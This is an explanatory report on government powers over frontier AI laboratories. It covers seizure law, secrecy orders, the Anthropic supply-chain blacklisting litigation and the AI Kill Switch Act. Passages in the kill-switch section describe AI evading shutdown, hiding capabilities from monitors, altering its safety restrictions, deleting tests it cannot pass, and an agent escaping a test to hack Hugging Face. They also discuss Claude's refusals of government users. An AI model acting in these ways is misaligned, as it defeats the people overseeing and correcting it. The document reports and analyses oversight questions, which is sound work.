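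- The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Courts and Congress had tolerated earlier seizures, mostly because statutes authorized them.

| Seizure | Claimed authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, December 1917 | A 1916 law on wartime transport | Congress guaranteed the owners payments based on their recent average earnings; the government returned the lines in 1920 |
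| North American Aviation's plant in California, June 1941 | Mainly the president's own powers, six months before the United States entered the war | Troops ended a strike, and the government left within a month |
| Montgomery Ward, a retailer, 1944 | The president's war powers and a 1943 law on wartime labour disputes | Soldiers carried the chairman out of his office; a trial judge ruled a second seizure illegal, an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court never settled it |
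| Steel mills, April 1952 | The president's own powers | The Supreme Court ended the seizure |

The seizure of the aircraft plant is the best precedent for seizing an AI company without a statute. Jackson had defended that seizure as attorney general. In 1952 he distinguished it from the seizure of the steel mills, partly on the ground that the aircraft maker was under contract to supply the government. Anthropic also had a defence contract, but it was willing to perform the contract as written, whereas a strike had stopped work at the aircraft plant.

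Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953, which a court could read as a refusal to give the president that power. A surviving section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a priority order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A chatbot with millions of civilian users doesn't fit that description well. A president who seized a frontier laboratory today would therefore probably be acting in Jackson's zone of twilight or against Congress's will, unless Congress passed a new law first. Going ahead after a court had ruled against him would be step four.

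Other governments have broader emergency powers on paper. In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, if an emergency threatens serious damage. The regulations lapse within a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 allows priority orders for semiconductors in a supply crisis, but it covers chip factories, not models.

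### Paying for what the government takes

The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which usually means the property's market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the clause. Model weights that a company keeps secret probably qualify.

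Taking a whole company would be very expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. The price of a copy of the weights is much less clear, because the maker would keep its own copy and could go on selling access. A court might award the value of a licence, or far more if the government let the weights leak to competitors. An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) avoids most of this cost, since the government pays for what it buys.

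Having to pay compensation would not delay a seizure, because owners generally sue for it afterwards. But the government still needs legal authority to seize property, even if it will pay for it later. When Truman seized the steel mills, his lawyers pointed out that the companies could claim damages later, and the Supreme Court still ended the seizure.

### *Learning Resources v. Trump* and emergency powers

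The Supreme Court ruled again on the limits of presidential economic power on February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, an educational toy maker challenged tariffs the president had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The act lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Court held 6–3 that this power does not include taxing imports.

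The six justices gave different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency or president who claims vast economic power must show that Congress clearly granted it. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

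IEEPA also lets a president block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the tariff ruling leaves those powers intact. An order cutting off named foreign customers from a model would therefore be easier to defend in court than the tariffs were, although the act's exemption for informational materials could be an obstacle. Several frontier companies have foreign shareholders, which might give the government an argument for taking over an American laboratory, but the act permits outright confiscation only of foreign property and only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack. The justices who ruled that the word "regulate" does not authorize tariffs would also be unlikely to read the act's phrase "direct and compel" as a power to redesign Claude.

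The tariff ruling is also relevant to the DPA. Rozenshtein expects courts to grow more sceptical the further a demand moves from priority access to an existing product, so the ruling makes a retraining order more vulnerable to legal challenge than a priority order. He also notes that Congress plainly meant the DPA to authorise some compulsion.

Court rulings also take time. The government collected tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court stopped it. If a company obeyed an order to retrain its model and won in court a year later, the government would already have used the altered model, so an early injunction would help the company far more than a late win.

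### Secrecy orders

A government can also control a technology by forbidding people to talk about it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel is "restricted data" unless the government declassifies it. The rule covers private citizens who never saw a government document, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge issued an injunction, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. An AI model that could produce a weapon design from public sources would raise the same problem on a larger scale. The act does not cover AI research in general, and Congress would have to amend it to make model weights or training methods secret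 from the moment they are created.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications on any subject. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Thousands of these orders are in force. Inventors can claim compensation, and those who disobey face up to two years in prison. A laboratory can avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and frontier companies already tend to protect their most valuable methods as trade secrets.

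Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so ordinary classification does not cover a discovery that a private company makes with its own money. If the company works under a classified contract, the contract can extend the government's control.

The US government has tested these limits before, with cryptography. In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two privately developed encryption devices, one of them invented by a university professor, but withdrew both orders after protests. The agency's director then turned to persuasion, and from the early 1980s many researchers voluntarily sent the NSA their papers before publication.

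### The request to pause cryptography research

The agency seems to have tried persuasion again in late 2026. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China could steal the work.

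The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

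Two days after the Times report, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. The companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the results and decided not to publish their methods. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

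The reports and the denial may describe the same conversations, since an agency can present a strong request as advice. The joint statement suggests that the government got much of the secrecy it wanted, but perhaps not the pause. It had little legal power to order one. The work wasn't nuclear, no one has reported a patent application for it, and a ban on mathematical research would face a serious free speech challenge. Commerce could have tried another export-control letter to keep the findings from foreign employees, and both companies had seen the effects of such a letter in June.

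VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The article compares this to a secret regulatory regime. It names no models and gives no reasons for the rejections, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is true, companies have accepted a form of licensing that the president expressly declined to create in his June order, and neither their customers nor a court can review the decisions.

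### Gradual influence and nationalization

Nationalization means the state takes ownership and control of a company. Writers on AI policy use "soft nationalization" for a slower process in which the government gains control through smaller measures, such as contracts, security rules, reporting duties and shares in the company, and keeps a full takeover as a last resort. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this process has already begun in the United States. It dates the start to 2023, when the Biden administration used the DPA's information-gathering powers to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

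The U.S. government has acquired shares in companies in other strategic industries. In 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as closing certain plants. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this new because Washington is intervening in individual companies outside any economic crisis. The government may do the same with AI companies. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, senior officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company.

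Owning shares does not always give a government control. The US government's stake in Intel came without a board seat. A golden share, however, lets a government block a company's decisions with almost no money invested. China has used small stakes of this kind, with the right to appoint a director, in subsidiaries of internet companies such as ByteDance. A state can also override a company's management without owning any of the company, as the Dutch government did in 2025 when it took control of major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia.

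Companies have reasons to cooperate with governments. Tech Policy Press suggests that a public stake could help AI companies with a crisis of legitimacy, as people worry about jobs, surveillance and the power of technology executives. Military contracts bring revenue and prestige. Staff also move between government and AI companies. OpenAI appointed a former NSA director to its board in 2024, and in 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as reserve officers. Such ties give officials information and a chance to be heard inside a company, but they don't let an official order it to retrain a model.

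In ordinary times, there is a strong case for expecting governments to rely on gradual influence. It needs no new statute, saves the government hundreds of billions of dollars, and leaves the engineers in their jobs. Keeping the engineers may matter most. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard identifies tacit knowledge, the know-how staff carry in their heads, as one of the central difficulties. If a government seized the weights but lost the researchers, its model would become more outdated every month.

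If every safety rule and reporting duty counts as soft nationalization, almost any future would confirm the forecast. The R Street Institute uses the term more narrowly, for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and by that definition the AI companies have so far got no further than reported talks. The forecast also assumes that the government has time and that the company will bargain. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business in February rather than accept the terms, and made its firmest testing commitments in June under an export-control order. In a war, or if officials believed that a laboratory was losing control of a dangerous system, they might not wait for a contract negotiation. Congress could write the terms of a takeover afterwards, as it did in 1918 within three months of the seizure of the railways.

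## Blacklisting a company, and how courts responded

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation bars the supplier from some or all government work. It also drives away customers and damages the company's reputation, but it doesn't switch off a model or force anyone to change one. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in September.

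### The two statutes

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used two procurement laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared the global trade in computer equipment had left military systems open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explain how the laws otherwise differ.

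| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Systems protected | Military systems for intelligence, command and weapons | Government information technology more broadly |
| Main safeguard | The secretary must explain to Congress why milder measures would not work | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
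| Where to sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

An exclusion under section 4713 could also spread to civilian agencies after an interagency review, according to CGTN (2026).

Either law would plainly cover a foreign router maker that hides spying code in its products. The courts had to decide whether either law also covered Anthropic, an American company that had openly refused to allow two uses of its product.

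### Orders broader than either law

On the afternoon of February 27, before anyone had written a formal finding, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. But he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

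Section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, and neither law lets him control what contractors do outside their government work. Under Hegseth's order, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude to do its accounts. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, also hold military contracts, so strict enforcement could have cut Anthropic off from the machines that run Claude. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors, but its lawyers would not agree to an injunction against the ban. The ban therefore falls at step four of the override scale, acting against the law.

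Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on March 4 but, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), did not see the determination itself until March 19. In the meantime, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all military units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

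Civilian agencies had acted before the paperwork was issued. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's post, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

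### The California case

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. In California it challenged the two directives and the section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, which suspended all three measures while the case continued. The law firm Jones Walker notes that she found Anthropic likely to win its free speech, due process and administrative law claims, and that the injunction took effect on April 2 after a seven-day pause. The injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

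On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Amodei published his refusal of the Pentagon's terms on February 26, and the directives came the next day. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had worked under similar restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its product and gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

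Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before blacklisting it. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and the government had shown no emergency that justified acting first. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, in which the court found that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese company Hesai respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

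Giving Anthropic a chance to respond might have changed the result, because Michael's memo made a basic technical error in warning that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that such access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The evidence also shows that if a government ordered Anthropic to switch off Claude, the company could not shut down the copies on these military systems.

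Lin called the government's record "slim". Michael's memo was the only risk analysis in it, although Pentagon regulations require an assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin treated this email, Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that officials did not really see the company as a saboteur.

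Anthropic lost one of its broader arguments, that the president had no constitutional power to issue his directive. Lin found that the company had barely developed the argument.

### The D.C. Circuit case

The Washington case concerned only the exclusion under section 4713. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges did not yet decide whether the exclusion was legal, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

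The government had also argued that the court could not suspend any exclusion, because the statute does not expressly allow it. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* explains that the judges avoided that question. If the government is right, a company blacklisted under section 4713 has no way to pause the exclusion while it waits for a ruling.

At the May 19 hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. The judges then asked for two more rounds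 of written argument, which lasted until August.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority thought these events gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

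The majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and let it respond. It agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

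Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

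### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Under section 3252, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic might act as "an adversary" who would subvert a military system, and she read the section as a law about covert attacks. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile motive. Training a model to refuse a lawful order could fit that wording. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

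The judges also considered different material. Lin reviewed the designation together with the president's and Hegseth's posts, so she could treat the posts as evidence of the motive for the designation. She also admitted Michael's March 4 email, which was not in the government's official file. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion, and Katsas wrote that heated language from officials is seldom a sound basis for judging whether their action is lawful.

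The two courts interpreted some of the same evidence differently. Lin discussed one case in which Claude had refused government requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude while talking to a software supplier. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin saw nothing in either incident to suggest sabotage, while the D.C. majority saw reasons to doubt that Claude would be reliable.

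The rulings depend largely on deference, the weight judges give to officials' own assessment of a danger. The D.C. majority treated the risks of a new military technology as a matter for the defense secretary to judge. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but held that it still had to give some concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning a covert act.

The government's best argument is that soldiers cannot depend on a supplier that might refuse them. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Pentagon testing might catch an obvious refusal, but it could miss one that appears only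 in unusual conditions. One weakness of the argument is that a new contract would not have removed hidden behaviour in the model, if that was the real danger. The two limits that Hegseth wanted removed existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The government answered that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. Lin replied that this reason did not appear in Michael's memo and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. This makes it hard to defend the finding that no milder measure was available, whichever statute applies.

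The D.C. majority's reading of section 4713 is therefore plausible, but its result requires a lot of deference to the government. The exclusion probably belongs at step two of the override scale, which covers stretched readings of ambiguous laws. If the full court adopts Henderson's view, the exclusion will have been unlawful from the start.

### What agencies and the military did

Lin noted in her August ruling that the government had complied with the California injunction for more than five months. The government argued that no agency had yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the March notice. The injunction did not require any agency to resume using Claude, and some business did not come back. One of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competing model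 for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The military did not stop using Claude at once. Hegseth's post required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, even though he had just declared the company a danger to it. The 180-day removal period ran until about September 1. April news reports cited in Lin's order said the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos. Little public evidence shows how much other military units used Claude during these months, or whether they had removed it by the deadline.

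The D.C. ruling may also affect more than the Pentagon's own systems. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If companies did so out of caution, the result would be much of the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

### How long the courts took

| Measure | Court decision | Days in between |
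|---|---|---|
| President's and Hegseth's directives, February 27 | Preliminary injunction, March 26 | 27 |
| President's and Hegseth's directives, February 27 | Summary judgment, August 27 | 181 |
| Section 4713 determination, March 3 | Refusal to suspend the exclusion, April 8 | 36 |
| Section 4713 determination, March 3 | Ruling for the government, September 25 | 206 |

This was quick for federal litigation. Anthropic took ten days to sue, and Lin issued the injunction 17 days later. With the seven-day pause, the directives stayed in force for 34 days in all.

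Anthropic could afford to wait because it had many customers outside government. Its revenue grew between April and June, according to news stories that the government cited in court. A smaller company that sold mainly to the Pentagon might have gone out of business before September. It would have had little hope of earlier help from the D.C. Circuit, which weighed one company's money against the needs of a war.

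The delay matters more when a government stops a model outright. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. If a challenge to them had moved as fast as the California case, the injunction would have come nine days after they ended. Frontier models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model only 63 days before it released Mythos 5. A developer that waited 206 days to win back the right to sell a model might find that its customers had moved to newer ones.

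Courts can act faster than they did here. A company whose product had just been shut off for millions of users could seek a temporary restraining order, and could show more immediate harm than a company that had lost a government customer. But officials would probably claim that the danger was just as immediate, and a court that deferred to them, as the D.C. Circuit did in April, would leave the model offline during the case.

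## Laws that would let officials order a shutdown

Export controls, the Defense Production Act and procurement laws gave the US government leverage over Anthropic, but Congress wrote none of them with frontier models in mind. A law written for such models would give officials clear authority, so they would not need to stretch older laws. The European Union already has one, and Chinese regulators can suspend almost any AI service offered to the public. American and British legislators debated such a law throughout the second half of 2026. By early December, no American bill had passed, and the British government had rejected the main British proposal.

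### Emergency powers already in force

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a general shutdown power. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president may close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment or have the government run it, with compensation for the owner. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. For radio stations, a proclaimed disaster or other national emergency is enough.

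The act's definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services that support it. A president could therefore argue that section 706 covers a data centre whose models answer users over cables. The argument is stronger for the centre's network links than for its chips, and closing only the links would cut off users but leave the model running. A president would also struggle to describe a malfunctioning American chatbot as a threat of war unless a foreign state had helped cause the malfunction. Using section 706 this way would be step two on the override scale. A company that refused would risk a fine of only $5,000, although its executives could face a year in prison.

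The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks eleven other laws officials could try, from the most realistic to the most speculative. Some are ready to use, while others would need new regulations first. But oversight is a broader aim than shutdown, and the power to demand information about a model doesn't include the power to stop it.

The British Civil Contingencies Act 2004 grants broader powers than section 706. In an emergency, ministers can make regulations to requisition property and ban specified activities, which could include running a data centre or a particular model. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. Disruption of energy, money, communications or health services can count as a threat to welfare. Ministers must also be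 satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying the regulations is three months.

Ministers didn't use the act even during the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law. In an AI emergency they would have to draft the regulations as events unfolded, and data centres would have had no duty to prepare for the order. In a Commons debate in June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He is right that no ready-made power exists, but the 2004 act would let ministers create one during an emergency.

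### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

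The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a young company with a dangerous model and few customers. Read literally, it would not cover a large company's newest model either. Fable 5 had earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would have covered it only if the revenue test counts all of a company's large models together. CISA could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

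The department could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means that one of these things has happened outside testing:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
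- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission. The drafters call this a loss-of-control scenario.

Most of these definitions do not require harm. A coding agent that deletes tests it cannot pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so a minor fault could technically allow an order. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

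In other respects the trigger is narrow. Officials could use the emergency power only after an incident had occurred, even if they had strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster. The bill also contains little about people misusing a model that works as designed. Nobody reported an attack that used the Fable 5 jailbreak, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. But it would not have stopped Commerce from using export controls.

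An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, determines that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.
2. The secretary orders the company to act. The order can cut off particular accounts, end all users' access, stop inference or shut the system down.
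3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and its operating records, warns users where practicable and confirms that it has complied. CISA then checks this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The request does not suspend the order.
5. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
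6. The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days of receiving it.

The model could therefore stay switched off for a week during the internal appeal. The bill requires no hearing before an order and sets no date on which an order expires. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order but has no deadline for doing so. Court review could also be slow, as it was in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case, and the bill does not specify whether the court could suspend an order during its review.

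A company that failed to maintain a shutdown capability could be fined up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. A company of that size that depended on one model could pay the maximum fine and still keep almost half its revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, $20 million is less than half an hour's revenue.

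The fine would also come late, since the department could impose it only after notice and a hearing. A lawsuit by the attorney general is probably the more effective threat, because a judge could order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refused. The bill also has a loophole for violations caused by a technical defect, which do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in a real emergency might therefore owe nothing if it fixed the mechanism in that time.

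### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and other AI software. The agent ran on both OpenAI's GPT and an OpenAI model not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI said it had been prompting models to attempt advanced hacking in an internal evaluation of their abilities. The agent got out of the test environment. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections for future training and testing.

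Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents it as a response to the attack. The attack probably affected the bill's timing more than its wording, because a copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before the disclosure, and already contains the exemption for testing.

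That exemption might have put the incident outside the bill. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone. An unreleased model has no revenue, so it might also fail to meet the $500 million threshold.

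The department could reasonably answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that an agent that has reached another company's network is no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. It could add that its staff had asked the agent to hack, although they presumably had not meant it to hack Hugging Face. Congress could settle the question by ending the exemption once a system acts on computers outside the test. Otherwise, the company and the department might argue about definitions during the kind of emergency the bill is for.

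### Objections to a shutdown power

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the bill would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". This overstates the power, since the secretary would need a covered incident and the response would have to be proportionate. But the bill defines loss of control loosely, and the order takes effect before any outsider reviews it. A secretary who disliked a company could probably find a qualifying incident. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object more generally that lawmakers have not made clear who should decide on a shutdown, what it should switch off and when it would be justified.

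An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* expects concentrated authority to order a shutdown to invite political or commercial abuse, and widely shared authority to be useless in an emergency. The bill leans towards speed, since one official decides and the courts review the decision later.

Supporters can answer that the government already shuts models down under vaguer laws. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process". Maldonado makes a similar case, using the June order, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), and calls for written notice, a chance to correct the fault, fixed timelines and an appeal. Before restricting an American model, officials should also have to show that open-weight and foreign models cannot already do the same thing.

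H.R. 9917 meets only part of that standard. It includes an appeal and a preference for measured steps, but it gives the company no chance to respond first. It also leaves the older laws in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another export-control letter instead. The bill would limit abuse only if Congress also restricted the use of those laws.

Another objection is that attackers could exploit the switch. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by two lawyers and technologists, argues that the requirement would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. Anyone who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could use it to stop every business that relied on the model. But makers of hosted models can already withdraw them, and the bill leaves the mechanism in the company's hands.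 The added risk would be greater if CISA's rules required a direct link that let officials operate the switch.

Disruption is a more immediate harm. Lawmakers cited by Maldonado say British hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers and to hesitate before relying on American models. The bill would require CISA to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) recommend matching the measure to the incident. Blocking accounts may be enough if criminals are misusing a public model, but an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures at once.

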